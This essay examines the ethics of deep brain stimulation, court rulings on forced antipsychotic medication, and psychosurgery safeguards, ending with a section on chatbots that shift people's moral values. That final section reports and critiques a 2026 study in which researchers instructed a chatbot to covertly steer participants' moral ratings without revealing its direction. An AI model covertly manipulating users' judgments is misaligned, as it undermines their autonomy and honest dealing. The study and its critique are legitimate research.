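Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a well-known case in which a patient wanted more current than his doctor would give him. The patient, a 33-year-old German man with OCD and severe anxiety, had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety was 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, he felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

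They settled on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both scales. The next day he said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" for the next few weeks. Synofzik refused. He and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, whose settings patients don't choose either.

Nautilus objects that everyone is an expert on their own mood, whereas few people understand their own heart rhythm. The man also made his request at 3 volts, so his doctors couldn't dismiss it as the product of euphoria. Synofzik and his colleagues had a better reason to refuse, since nobody had shown that more stimulation would do him good. The margin was also narrow, because raising the stimulation by one volt had turned bliss into anxiety. Synofzik might have offered a short trial slightly above 3 volts, with a set date for turning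 it back down. Refusing also had a downside, because the man later stopped coming for check-ups and his doctors lost track of him.

In a 1986 case, an American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days stimulating herself. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She could have stopped at any time, but she sought help only because her family pressured her.

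Some of the 23 researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) would limit patients' control of the device when the electrodes are in the brain's reward system. One approved of letting patients turn it on and off but not adjust the strength. This division is sensible because a patient who wants less stimulation is refusing treatment, which she has a strong right to do, while one who wants more needs a doctor to agree that it will help her.

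Whether stimulation continues can also depend on a battery or a company. Non-rechargeable batteries like the German patient's need replacing every three to five years. When one runs down, the effects of stimulation fade as they would if someone had switched the device off, but nobody has chosen the time. When this happened to Mr B., he spent an evening listening to the Rolling Stones. Adrian would probably relapse, since his compulsions came straight back when his doctors tried other settings. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that patients with Tourette syndrome use up batteries especially fast, and that insurers don't pay for replacements because the treatment isn't approved.

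Some patients lose the implant altogether. Rita Leggett had severe epilepsy from the age of three and could not go to the supermarket alone. In 2010, when she was 49, she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, according to the Star-Telegram. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* draws on interviews over six years with one participant, who felt more able to act and more continuous as a person with the implant, and suffered lasting trauma after its removal. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) discuss what appears to be the same case and call the removal non-voluntary. They point to a gap in the rules on what researchers and sponsors owe participants after a trial.

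The implant was a brain-computer interface, not a deep brain stimulator, and one case can't show how often removal does such harm. But the case counts against the idea that taking a device out simply returns a patient to where she started, because Leggett had known only life with epilepsy before the trial and now knew what life with the implant was like.

In adaptive devices, an algorithm partly controls the stimulation and adjusts the current automatically. Of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed, 65 per cent raised concerns about this adjustment and 57 per cent about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a device that misclassified a patient's joy at a family wedding as hypomania and reduced the current, so that his depression or OCD returned during the celebrations. Another suggested that the device alert the patient before making a change, so that he could override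 it.

An alert would suit slow changes in mood better than second-by-second adjustments for tremor, which nobody could approve one at a time. Not every patient wants more control. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which most people with conventional DBS preferred clinicians to manage the settings. One researcher they interviewed thought the trials' design greatly reduced the worry, because patients could switch back to conventional stimulation at any time.

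Adaptive stimulation also makes it harder to ask a patient the same question twice. If Ruth's device varied the current all day, she would have no single "on" state in which her doctors could consult her. They would have to hold the current at a fixed level first, and even then she would be answering in a state she was rarely in. A log of the adjustments would help. If Joan had such a device, her neurologist could check whether the current was unusually high on the day she booked the cruise.

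### When the off switch lowers the bar

Reversibility makes it easier to justify trying DBS when an unwanted effect would fade soon after the settings were changed, the patient could recognise the effect, and someone would act if she complained. All three conditions held for the woman in the Amsterdam study whose new sexual appetite felt like another person standing next to her. Because such effects can be reversed, doctors can reasonably accept more uncertainty about them than they could before surgery that destroys tissue.

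The off switch is false reassurance when the patient likes the change, as in Joan's case, because she won't want to use it. It is also false reassurance when stopping would be unbearable. The Dutch patient could have asked his doctors to turn off the stimulation at any time, but he would then have been unable to get out of bed. A treatment that a patient can't bear to stop is reversible only in a technical sense, and the patient may continue it without welcoming its other effects.

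The option to switch stimulation off also becomes less valuable over time. In the first month, a patient who turns the current down may get back nearly everything she had. After five years, she may have changed jobs, divorced or spent her pension, and her brain may have adapted to the current. Joan's neurologist should therefore offer her a few weeks at a lower setting now, while she can still cancel the cruise.

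## When may the state medicate someone against their will?

Nobody can make Joan accept her neurologist's offer of a lower setting. But a prisoner or detained psychiatric patient who refuses an antipsychotic may be given it anyway, by injection if necessary. The law allows this on three main grounds: the person is dangerous, she lacks decision-making capacity, or the state wants to try or punish her and she is too ill for it. The same drug may be used in each case, and it isn't always meant to benefit the patient.

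### Danger

Walter Harper, who was serving a sentence for robbery in Washington State, took antipsychotics willingly for years and then refused them in November 1982. His records listed at least 20 serious assaults on staff and other inmates, which his doctors attributed to his illness. The prison's policy allowed staff to medicate an objecting inmate who had a mental disorder and was either gravely disabled or likely to do serious harm. After a psychiatrist prescribed the drug, another psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official held a hearing. Harper could question witnesses with the help of a lay adviser, but he had no lawyer, and no judge took part. The prison medicated him for about a year.

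In *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a prison may medicate a seriously mentally ill inmate against his will if he is dangerous and the treatment is in his medical interest. Harper, the inmate, had argued that the state should have to show both that he lacked capacity and that he would have agreed to the drug if competent (a "substituted judgment"). The majority rejected this argument because it ignored the prison's need to reduce the danger he posed. An American prisoner can therefore lose the right to refuse even if he has full capacity.

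Staff have a right to protection from assault, but a locked room might also protect them. The majority answered that physical restraints work only briefly and can injure both the inmate and the staff, and that Harper had not shown seclusion to be an acceptable substitute. This is convincing for a man who attacks people whenever he is unmedicated, but less so for a man with capacity who would rather live apart from other inmates than take the drug. Under the Court's test, he would have to show that living apart would place almost no burden on the prison.

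### A fair trial

David Riggins was awaiting trial in Nevada for murder and robbery when he told a jail psychiatrist that he was hearing voices and that the antipsychotic Mellaril had helped him before. The psychiatrist gradually raised his dose from 100 to 800 milligrams a day. Riggins planned to plead insanity, and his lawyers asked the judge to suspend the drug so that jurors could see his true mental state. The judge refused in a one-page order that gave no reasons. Riggins testified while on the drug, and the jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

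In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court reversed Riggins's conviction because the trial judge had made him keep taking an antipsychotic during his trial without finding that it was necessary or considering alternatives. The high dose might have affected what he said in court, how well he followed the trial and how well he talked to his lawyers. Expert witnesses could explain his calm appearance to the jury, but they couldn't undo any effect the drug had on his testimony.

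Justice Anthony Kennedy went further in a separate opinion. Jurors watch a defendant throughout a trial, and antipsychotics can make him restless, drowsy or expressionless. Kennedy wrote that medicating a defendant to change his behaviour was like tampering with evidence. He would forbid it unless the state showed that side effects would not alter the defendant's reactions or make him less able to help his lawyer.

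Riggins would not have appeared neutral to the jury either way, because his illness would have shaped his behaviour off the drug as much as the drug did while he took it. But he was on trial for his life, and the judge had already found him competent, so he had a better claim than the prosecution to choose how he appeared.

### Sell's four conditions

Charles Sell, a dentist charged with fraud and later with attempted murder, was too ill to stand trial and refused medication. Lower courts approved forcing it on him solely to make him competent, meaning able to understand the proceedings and help his lawyer. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned that approval and set four conditions for forcibly medicating someone for this purpose. It added that cases meeting them "may be rare".

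Victor, an invented bookkeeper of 45, is charged with stealing $400,000 from clients. He believes the prosecution has replaced his lawyer with an actor, so he won't speak to him. He has never hurt anyone. Ten years ago the antipsychotic haloperidol quietened his suspicions but made him so restless that he couldn't sit through a meal. He knows it might work again, and says he would rather be suspicious. The conditions would apply to him as follows:

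1. Important government interests must be at stake. Victor's alleged fraud counts, because the Court included serious crimes against property. But he has already spent 26 months in custody and would probably get about 36 if convicted, which weakens the case for a trial. The prospect of a long stay in a psychiatric hospital would weaken it too, but a harmless man is unlikely to face one.
2. The drug must be substantially likely to make him competent, and substantially unlikely to cause side effects that would make the trial unfair. Suppose the chance of restoring his competence is 80 per cent, and a quarter of patients restored this way are too restless or sedated to defend themselves properly. His chance of being both competent and fairly tried is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. The Court set no figure, but a judge could reasonably think that too low.
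3. Medication must be necessary, with no less intrusive treatment likely to do as well. The judge should also consider ordering Victor to take tablets, on pain of punishment for contempt, before allowing injections.
4. The drug must be in his best medical interest. Treating psychosis usually is, but his history is a good reason to propose something other than haloperidol.

The prosecution should lose if it asks to use haloperidol. It might win with a drug that Victor tolerates better, especially if he faced a longer sentence. The judge has to give weight to Victor's liberty to refuse, but doesn't have to decide whether his reason is good.

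The Court told judges to consider whether danger or the patient's own interests justify medication before they consider medicating him to make him competent for trial. The Court said that if neither does, judges should ask why it is medically appropriate to force a drug on someone who isn't dangerous and can decide about treatment himself. Victor may be such a person, because someone can be incompetent to stand trial and still be able to decide about a drug.

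### How often it works, and what it costs

Forced medication usually restores competence. In *The Sell Effect* (2013), Cochrane, Herbel and colleagues examined all 132 defendants whom the US federal system had medicated under *Sell* over six years, and 79 per cent became competent. Herbel and Stelmach had earlier studied 22 defendants with delusional disorder, which many psychiatrists think responds poorly to drugs, and 17 became competent.

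Neither study had a control group, so some of these defendants might have recovered anyway. Judges had approved medication under *Sell* only where they expected it to work, which should raise the success rate. A defendant can also become competent without feeling that his mind is his own again or being glad of the change.

The harms of forced antipsychotic treatment vary widely. Acute dystonia, a severe involuntary spasm of the upper body, tongue, throat or eyes, can be frightening, but another drug can relieve it within minutes. Tardive dyskinesia, which causes repetitive movements of the face and limbs, can be permanent. Newer antipsychotics cause fewer movement problems, but several lead to weight gain and diabetes. Forcing medication on a patient may also damage his trust in the doctors he will need after the trial.

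### Restoring a prisoner for execution

The US Constitution forbids executing someone who is insane. Under the standard federal courts drew from *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the prisoner must know that he is about to be executed, and why. Some prisoners meet this standard only while they take antipsychotics.

Michael Perry, who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia at 16, killed five members of his family in Louisiana in 1983. A trial judge ordered the state to medicate him, by force if necessary, so that it could execute him. The Louisiana Supreme Court struck down the order under the state constitution in *State v. Perry* (1992). The majority held that a doctor who gives a drug for this purpose is helping to punish the prisoner, not treating him. It also held that the order violated Perry's right to decide about his own treatment and to control his own mind and thoughts.

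Charles Singleton's case in Arkansas was less clear-cut. He had been sentenced to death for killing a shopkeeper, Mary Lou York, in 1979. In 1997 a prison panel ordered medication because he was a danger to himself and others, and the state set an execution date after his symptoms had eased. Singleton argued that once the date was set, the drug was no longer in his medical interest. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Singleton v. Norris* (2003) by a vote of six to five, according to Psychiatric Times. The majority said his medical interests had to be judged without regard to the execution date, and that "eligibility for execution is the only unwanted consequence of the medication". Arkansas executed him in January 2004.

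Louisiana wanted to medicate Perry to execute him, while Arkansas had first medicated Singleton for safety. *Competency to be executed and forced medication* (Zonana, 2003) reads the *Singleton* ruling narrowly, as allowing a state to continue medication that it began because a prisoner was dangerous. But Arkansas had spent twenty years trying to execute Singleton, so it was unlikely to have only his health in mind. Judge Gerald Heaney, who dissented, thought no court could reliably determine whether a state was medicating a prisoner to treat him or to execute him. He would have let Arkansas go on treating Singleton but permanently barred it from executing him.

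Heaney's solution also spares doctors a choice between leaving a patient in torment and preparing him for execution. But to stay alive, a prisoner might exaggerate his need for medication. The majority noted that Singleton, who was by then taking his drugs voluntarily, became enraged when a doctor told him the medication no longer counted as forced. Still, a court can test whether someone becomes psychotic without medication, and this had happened to Singleton repeatedly.

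### Giving refusal more weight

Outside prisons, several American states protect a refusal more strongly than *Harper* does. In Massachusetts, since *Rogers v. Commissioner* (1983), a judge must find that a patient lacks capacity before doctors can medicate her against her will, except in an emergency. The judge must then determine what she would choose if competent, considering her stated preferences, her religious beliefs, the effect on her family and the likely side effects. New York's highest court also required a judicial finding of incapacity in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), but New York judges consider the patient's best interests and any less intrusive alternative.

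Substituted judgment works for a woman who fell ill at 40 and whose sister can say what she thought about medicines before then, but it doesn't help much with someone like Perry, who was already ill at 16.

In 2017 Norway made lack of capacity a condition for most compulsory psychiatric care, with an exception for people who pose a serious danger to their own lives or to others. A Norwegian with schizophrenia who has capacity can therefore usually refuse an antipsychotic, much as a diabetic can refuse insulin. Critics worry that some patients now become much sicker before anyone can help them. A patient may also regain capacity on the drug, decide to stop taking it and lose capacity again. As with the Dutch patient who chose mania, her doctors must then decide in which state to ask her what she wants.

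In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to medicate a detained patient even if she has capacity and refuses. The Mental Health Act 2025, which reforms it, became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Under the new provisions, doctors will need a compelling reason and a second doctor's certificate to override a refusal made with capacity, except in emergencies. But in *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, Camden Council tells practitioners not to expect substantial changes before 2027, and to follow the 1983 Act until the new provisions take effect.

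The critical psychiatry blog post *Will new Mental Health Act make much difference?* (2025) accepts that the criteria for detention are now tighter, but calls the reform a lost opportunity for a truly rights-based review. The new Act requires doctors to justify their decisions more fully, but they can still medicate a patient with capacity against her will, even though she could generally refuse treatment for cancer.

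The UN committee on disability rights would go much further than Norway. Article 12 of the disability convention says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In a 2014 comment, the committee took this to mean that states may not take away someone's right to decide because she does badly on a test of mental capacity. It said states should help her decide and, if nobody can establish what she wants, follow the best interpretation of her "will and preferences".

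Many psychiatrists and lawyers reject this interpretation. The psychiatrist George Szmukler points out that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. A woman who has always wanted to raise her children may refuse food and medicine because voices tell her that both are poisoned. She could die if her helpers follow her present preference, but to follow her lasting will they have to override her refusal. The committee is right that assessors can mistake disagreement for incapacity, which is a reason to make them prove incapacity to a judge but not a good reason to leave this woman untreated.

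### Whose mind does the drug produce?

In *Riggins*, the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that the mental health produced by antipsychotics is "no more inauthentic or alien to the patient" than the physical health produced by penicillin. On this view, the drug restores a mind that psychosis had taken over. Heaney disagreed in *Singleton*, writing that "drug-induced sanity is not the same as true sanity", because the drugs only mask the illness.

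Heaney's point about masking is weak, because a diabetic depends on insulin every day and we don't call her health artificial. *Denouement of an Execution Competency Case* (1995) similarly criticizes the *Perry* court for relying on a distorted and highly critical picture of standard treatment.

Heaney had better evidence that Singleton had not fully recovered. In 2000 Singleton told a psychologist that he was God and that execution would stop his breathing but a judge could start it again. In December 2001 he wrote to the court that Mary Lou York was still alive and waiting for him. He had missed some medication before he saw the psychologist, but the drugs had failed to control his symptoms at other times too. He could state why Arkansas planned to execute him, but he seems not to have understood what that meant. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), after Singleton's death, the Supreme Court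 held that a prisoner's awareness of the reason for his execution isn't enough to make him competent to be executed.

When an antipsychotic does work, it often removes obstacles to a person's own judgment. Singleton sometimes saw his food turn to worms, and he could hardly judge what to eat until that stopped. If a patient's long-held values guide her again after treatment, the drug has restored something that was hers. But the same drug can leave her sedated and indifferent, and the purpose of treatment affects which result her doctors accept. For example, a prosecutor needs a defendant who can sit still and answer questions, and a man could do both while being too numb to care about his children.

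One test of whether the state believes it is restoring a person's mind is whether it then lets him refuse the next dose. A capacity-based law does. The Eighth Circuit held that Arkansas could execute Singleton because he was competent, but also that it would have to medicate him again if he refused. These holdings don't strictly contradict each other, because competence for execution is a lower standard than capacity to decide about treatment. Still, the state would have accepted that he was well enough to be punished without letting him refuse the drug.

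People who fear that the state will shape minds as it chooses often appeal to a right to mental integrity, a right against serious interference with one's thoughts and feelings. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN disability convention both protect mental as well as physical integrity. Suppose a prison secretly put a harmless calming drug in the inmates' tea. A right to bodily integrity alone doesn't explain well why this would be a serious wrong, since the drug would barely interfere with their bodies.

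The right can't be absolute, though the Louisiana court came close to saying it was when it put the operations of the mind entirely beyond the government's control. Prison itself changes how people think and feel, and courts order offenders to take classes meant to change their attitudes. *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), by the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, distinguishes influences that work through a person's own reasoning from those that bypass it. Psychosis bypasses reasoning just as an injection does, so someone who values her mental integrity may have good reason to want treatment, even if she can't see it while she is ill. The right does require the state to justify the change to her mind as well as the injection.

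The claim that the drug returns a person's own mind is strongest when she lacks capacity. Her doctors are supposed to act for her, people who knew her can say what she valued, and she can refuse further treatment once she recovers. Her later gratitude is weaker support, for the reasons given earlier. The claim is less persuasive if she has been ill since childhood or has lived contentedly for decades with an odd belief.

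The opposing argument is strongest when the state wants to carry out a death sentence, because it would restore the prisoner's mind only so that it could kill him. The argument is also strong for many trials. Victor would be made to think more clearly for the prosecution's benefit, and he would again suffer effects of the drug that he wants to avoid. A trial could clear him, but he should decide whether that chance is worth taking the drug.

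A nurse is entitled not to be attacked whether the drug restores Harper's real self or suppresses it, so neither argument settles whether the state may medicate him because he is dangerous. But her safety justifies only as much medication as it takes to protect her, and only while he remains dangerous.

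## What safeguards surround treatments that may alter personality?

A Canadian court can order treatment to make a defendant like Victor fit for trial, but it can't order psychosurgery, meaning brain surgery intended to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Many places have special laws on such operations. Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, note that several date from the public reaction against lobotomy, which surgeons went on performing, especially in the United States, until the late 1960s. Utah even made it a crime to give someone psychiatric treatment in order to change her faith in God. (Ruth's doctors would be safe there, since they meant only to treat her depression.)

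Some of these laws also cover DBS for psychiatric illness. Elena, a fictional 38-year-old teacher in Melbourne, has OCD and spends six hours a day checking taps and locks. Her psychiatrist has suggested DBS. *Consensus on guidelines for stereotactic neurosurgery for psychiatric disorders* (Nuttin, Wu and colleagues, 2014) sets out what her doctors should do. International societies of neurosurgeons and psychiatrists approved these guidelines, which aren't law.

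### Have other treatments failed?

An operation Elena didn't need would expose her to the risk of bleeding, infection and personality change. Under the guidelines, her doctors must therefore document that she received standard treatments, such as drugs and cognitive behavioural therapy, at an adequate dose and for long enough, and that these didn't help enough or had disabling side effects. She must also be unlikely to recover on her own and have a real prospect of improving with surgery.

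Some governments also restrict which illnesses doctors may treat with psychosurgery. Chile allows it only for severe depression or OCD that has not responded to treatment, and China forbids it for schizophrenia.

This safeguard is inexact. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* points out that doctors have no uniform way of deciding when an illness has resisted treatment. If Elena has tried three drugs but never had good therapy, one clinic might accept her and another might send her to a therapist first.

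The rule also selects people who may feel they have nothing left to try. Nuttin and colleagues warn that desperate patients may rush into surgery, which is one reason for someone outside the team to review the case.

### Who else has to agree?

Elena's surgeon may believe in the operation too strongly, or receive research money from the company that makes the device. Under the guidelines, the surgeon, psychiatrist and other members of the team must all agree on the decision, and if they don't, they should ask outside experts. An independent ethics committee should oversee all psychiatric neurosurgery.

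As of about 2020, the law in Elena's state of Victoria went further. Her psychiatrist would have had to apply to a mental health tribunal, which had 30 business days to decide. Western Australia gave its own tribunal unusually detailed instructions. It could approve psychosurgery only if satisfied that

- the patient had given informed consent;
- the operation had clinical merit and was appropriate for her;
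- she had tried every reasonably available alternative likely to give lasting benefit;
- the surgeon was suitably qualified and experienced;
- the hospital was suitable.

The tribunal also had to consider the views of her carers and close family, and what would happen to her without the operation.

Whether a patient gets such a review depends a good deal on where she lives and how her illness is classified. Scotland required an independent doctor and two laypeople to certify a patient's consent to psychiatric DBS. The equivalent English rule covered only operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning. New South Wales banned psychiatric DBS but exempted operations for Parkinson's disease, so Joan could have had her implant in Sydney without going before a tribunal. Chandler and colleagues doubt that patients are less vulnerable when their illness has a known physical cause. They report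 that Victoria's former review board received five applications from people in other Australian states between 2007 and 2012.

There is little evidence that independent review improves outcomes. Nuttin and colleagues call outside advice very useful, but the study they cite describes a Flemish advisory board, and the study's three authors also helped to write the guidelines. Nobody seems to have compared patients who went through a review with similar patients who didn't. Review also takes time, and a tribunal may refuse an operation that a capable patient wants and that doctors who know her better recommend.

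### Does anyone tell her about personality?

If Elena agrees to an operation to stop her checking, and nobody tells her that she may become blunter or more impulsive, she hasn't agreed to that risk. Nuttin and colleagues want doctors to explain the known risks, the possibility of unknown ones, and how little anyone knows about long-term results. They also say doctors should regularly confirm that she still consents. But their section on consent doesn't mention personality.

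They discuss personality change only under follow-up, where they say it isn't a problem in itself. Mental illness often changes people for the worse, and reversing those changes is part of the purpose of surgery. That is reasonable, but it makes disclosure more important. Elena's doctors may count her new boldness as a success, and she should have a chance to say beforehand whether she would see it that way.

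In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a newer and broader statement, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for free and informed consent, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on, so Elena couldn't rely on it in court.

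There seems to be no published audit of how many hospitals' consent forms mention personality change. Even a good form may have little lasting effect, because many patients remember key consent information poorly after DBS, according to *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*. A patient who forgets the warning may blame a new short temper on stress at work and never report it.

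About three quarters of the DBS trial researchers interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues raised concerns about consent, and more than half had met such problems in their own studies. Some patients see DBS as a "silver bullet" or forget that they are in an experiment. They may also find it hard to refuse when their own doctor is running the trial.

One conversation before surgery is therefore not enough. Connecticut's law makes written consent to psychosurgery lapse after 30 days, which forces doctors to ask again if the operation is delayed. Elena's doctors could also ask her to explain the possible changes in her own words, and repeat the warning when they switch on the device, which is when she will need it. (The enhanced consent proposed for psychedelic therapy would cover similar ground.)

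### Do warnings frighten away people who would benefit?

Suppose a clinic warns 100 people with severe OCD that surgery may change their personality, and ten of them decide against it. If 60 per cent of patients benefit from the surgery, about six of those ten miss out on a real improvement. If 5 per cent of patients would have a lasting, unwelcome personality change, the ten refusals prevent an average of 0.5 such changes. Judged by these results alone, the clinic should not have given the warning.

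The figures of ten and five are invented, because nobody seems to have tested whether such warnings deter patients or measured how often lasting changes occur. The calculation also assumes that the ten are typical, but they are probably the people who would mind a change in personality most. Consent is meant to protect a woman who would have refused if she had known the risk, even if the odds were in her favour.

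Avoiding the subject wouldn't keep patients from worrying, either. Sremic and colleagues report that candidates for DBS often already fear unwanted changes, and someone whose doctor doesn't discuss them may turn to the internet. The objection is a good reason to word the warning carefully. Elena's doctor can tell her that most OCD patients in the Amsterdam interviews felt more like themselves, that a few people change in ways they or their families dislike, and that adjusting the stimulation settings often helps. This is more accurate, and probably less frightening, than telling her only that DBS can change her personality.

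### What should doctors record before the operation?

The guidelines require an assessment before surgery that covers Elena's personality, relationships, goals and expectations, as well as her thinking and mental state. A year after surgery, her sister may complain that Elena has become selfish. Without a record from before the operation, they could only compare her with their memories, which the operation may have influenced.

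A standard personality questionnaire may miss what matters to a patient, which is why Merner and colleagues asked patients to name the characteristics they most feared losing. Elena should also name the ones she hopes to lose. If she lists "careful" among her virtues, her doctor needs to know whether she means careful with her pupils' feelings or careful about taps, because the treatment is supposed to reduce only the second.

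Such a record could change her treatment. Suppose Elena wrote that she valued her patience with her pupils, and six months later her compulsions have gone but she shouts at the class. Her symptom score would be excellent, but the record would give her doctors a reason to try another setting. It is not known whether doctors act on such records. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) include this method in their review, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, and note a general lack of randomised trials. Researchers could give the records to half the clinicians in a study and see whether they adjusted the stimulation differently from the rest.

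### Who watches for changes afterwards?

After surgery, a personality change may grow or do damage before anyone acts. The guidelines call for regular neurological, psychiatric and psychological assessments and for all side effects to be recorded. Victoria required a psychiatrist to report the results to the state's chief psychiatrist within three months of surgery and again between nine and twelve months after it. The first report is well timed for early changes, but neither report would cover a change that developed in the third year.

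Doctors can limit the harm by raising the current slowly, as doctors in Ghent learned from the man with the rooftop swimming pool, and by changing the settings if symptoms appear. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, not controlled trials, but it is more direct than the evidence for most of the other safeguards. Comparing the patient's behavior with the current on and off can also help show whether the current is responsible.

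Elena may be the last to notice that she has changed. Pham and colleagues expected this problem when they planned their Oslo study, *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, because the brain circuits involved in Parkinson's disease may also affect people's awareness of their own deficits. They therefore asked relatives as well as patients. Only the relatives noticed a loss of forethought, the finding that de Haan and colleagues cite. This supports asking both, though it doesn't prove that the relatives were right. Under the guidelines, doctors should also consider how the family sees the outcome.

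Doctors still have to decide how to respond when a relative reports a change in personality. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives* describes a woman with severe Tourette syndrome who preferred her more "normal" self after DBS, while her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Her doctors had good reason to look into the timing of those changes, but not to lower the current just to restore her earlier views.

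### What if the change is unwelcome?

Elena and her doctors should agree before surgery what they will do if something goes wrong. Otherwise they may have to negotiate while she is in high spirits and her savings are disappearing. Joan made a plan of this kind when she instructed her surgeon, but she didn't specify who would decide whether she had become careless, or what should happen if she disagreed.

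A better plan for Elena would name the warning signs, the person who may report them, a setting to return to, and someone to manage her bank account temporarily. It could also commit her doctors to an early appointment and a trial of another setting, if she agreed at the time. The plan couldn't bind her while she had capacity, but it would make sure she and her doctors talked.

Psychosurgery laws don't usually require such a plan. Chandler and colleagues found that these laws mostly deal with eligibility, approval and reporting. *Functional psychosurgery in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, notes growing support for psychiatric advance directives, which could serve the purpose. No study seems to have tested these directives in people with DBS.

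### Who looks after the device when a trial ends?

If Elena receives her implant in a trial, she will need a doctor, replacement parts and perhaps a new battery long after the researchers publish their results. Without them she could relapse or, like Rita Leggett, lose a device she has come to depend on. Nuttin and colleagues say doctors must keep following every patient until a suitable colleague takes over. They also say research protocols should support at least five to ten years of follow-up, but they don't say who should pay for the device.

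Nine of the 23 researchers whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. One described a team that replaced participants' experimental stimulators with rechargeable conventional ones, and thought the batteries would last about nine years. The arrangement is generous, but Elena would be only in her late forties when the batteries ran out. UNESCO's recommendation covers a device's whole life, from design to disposal, but it is non-binding and doesn't oblige a company to pay for a battery.

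### Which safeguards rest on evidence?

Adjusting the stimulator settings has the best support, and the Oslo results give some reason to ask relatives. The requirement that other treatments have failed first is based on the known risks of brain surgery, though the exact threshold is a matter of judgment. Independent review, warnings about personality, records of values, written plans and aftercare are precautions, although the harm that aftercare is meant to prevent is well documented in at least one patient.

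Precaution is a good enough reason for measures that take little time or money. Spending an hour recording what a patient like Elena values is worthwhile even if the record matters for only one patient in fifty. Bans and compulsory tribunals can deny treatment to people who are suffering badly, so governments that impose these measures should try to learn whether they help. Victoria could begin by comparing the reports it receives after surgery with what happens to the patients its tribunal turns down.

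## Which of these lessons apply to AI systems that change people's values?

Elena's doctors know when her treatment starts, so they can warn her and write down what she cares about beforehand. A woman who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her boyfriend expects advice, and may not notice if the conversation changes her idea of what partners owe each other. The safeguards for brain treatments can help her only if the reasons for them also apply to changes caused by a conversation.

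### Can a chatbot change moral judgments?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 people (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes of mildly bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scene again.

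In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene with the participant. The researchers had instructed it to push her rating towards the middle of the scale without ever revealing which way it was pushing. Using questions and comparisons, it brought up mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if her rating was above 5, and aggravating ones, such as harm he should have foreseen, if it was below 5. If her rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot made small talk, such as asking whether she preferred cats or dogs.

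Forty-seven people rated the scenes again about two weeks later. Their average ratings were:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the effects on those ratings were weak and inconsistent.

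The immediate shift was probably more than chance. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, so Teng and colleagues compared ratings in the persuasion condition with ratings in the small-talk condition that had started on the same side of 5. Straight after the conversation, only the ratings in the persuasion condition had moved. Two weeks later, however, small-talk ratings that began above 5 had also fallen, so some of the lasting change might have happened without persuasion.

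The study's overall index of persuasion doesn't remove this problem. It counted any move towards the middle as a success in the persuasion rounds, but in the small-talk rounds it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so the same drift would tend to cancel out there.

The experiment also can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about a scene for five more minutes, which nobody did in the small-talk rounds. A chatbot that discussed the scene even-handedly would have been a better comparison. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their evidence is that people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. They don't report asking participants whether they felt steered.

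Someone who lowers her rating of the manager from 7.5 to 7 has changed her judgment of one case. She may value fairness as much as before but have thought of an excuse for him. A change in her values would have to show up across many cases and in her behavior. The study is therefore fair evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgments for a few minutes, weaker evidence that the shift lasts, and little evidence that it changes values.

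### How often might it happen in ordinary use?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. The main classifier came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

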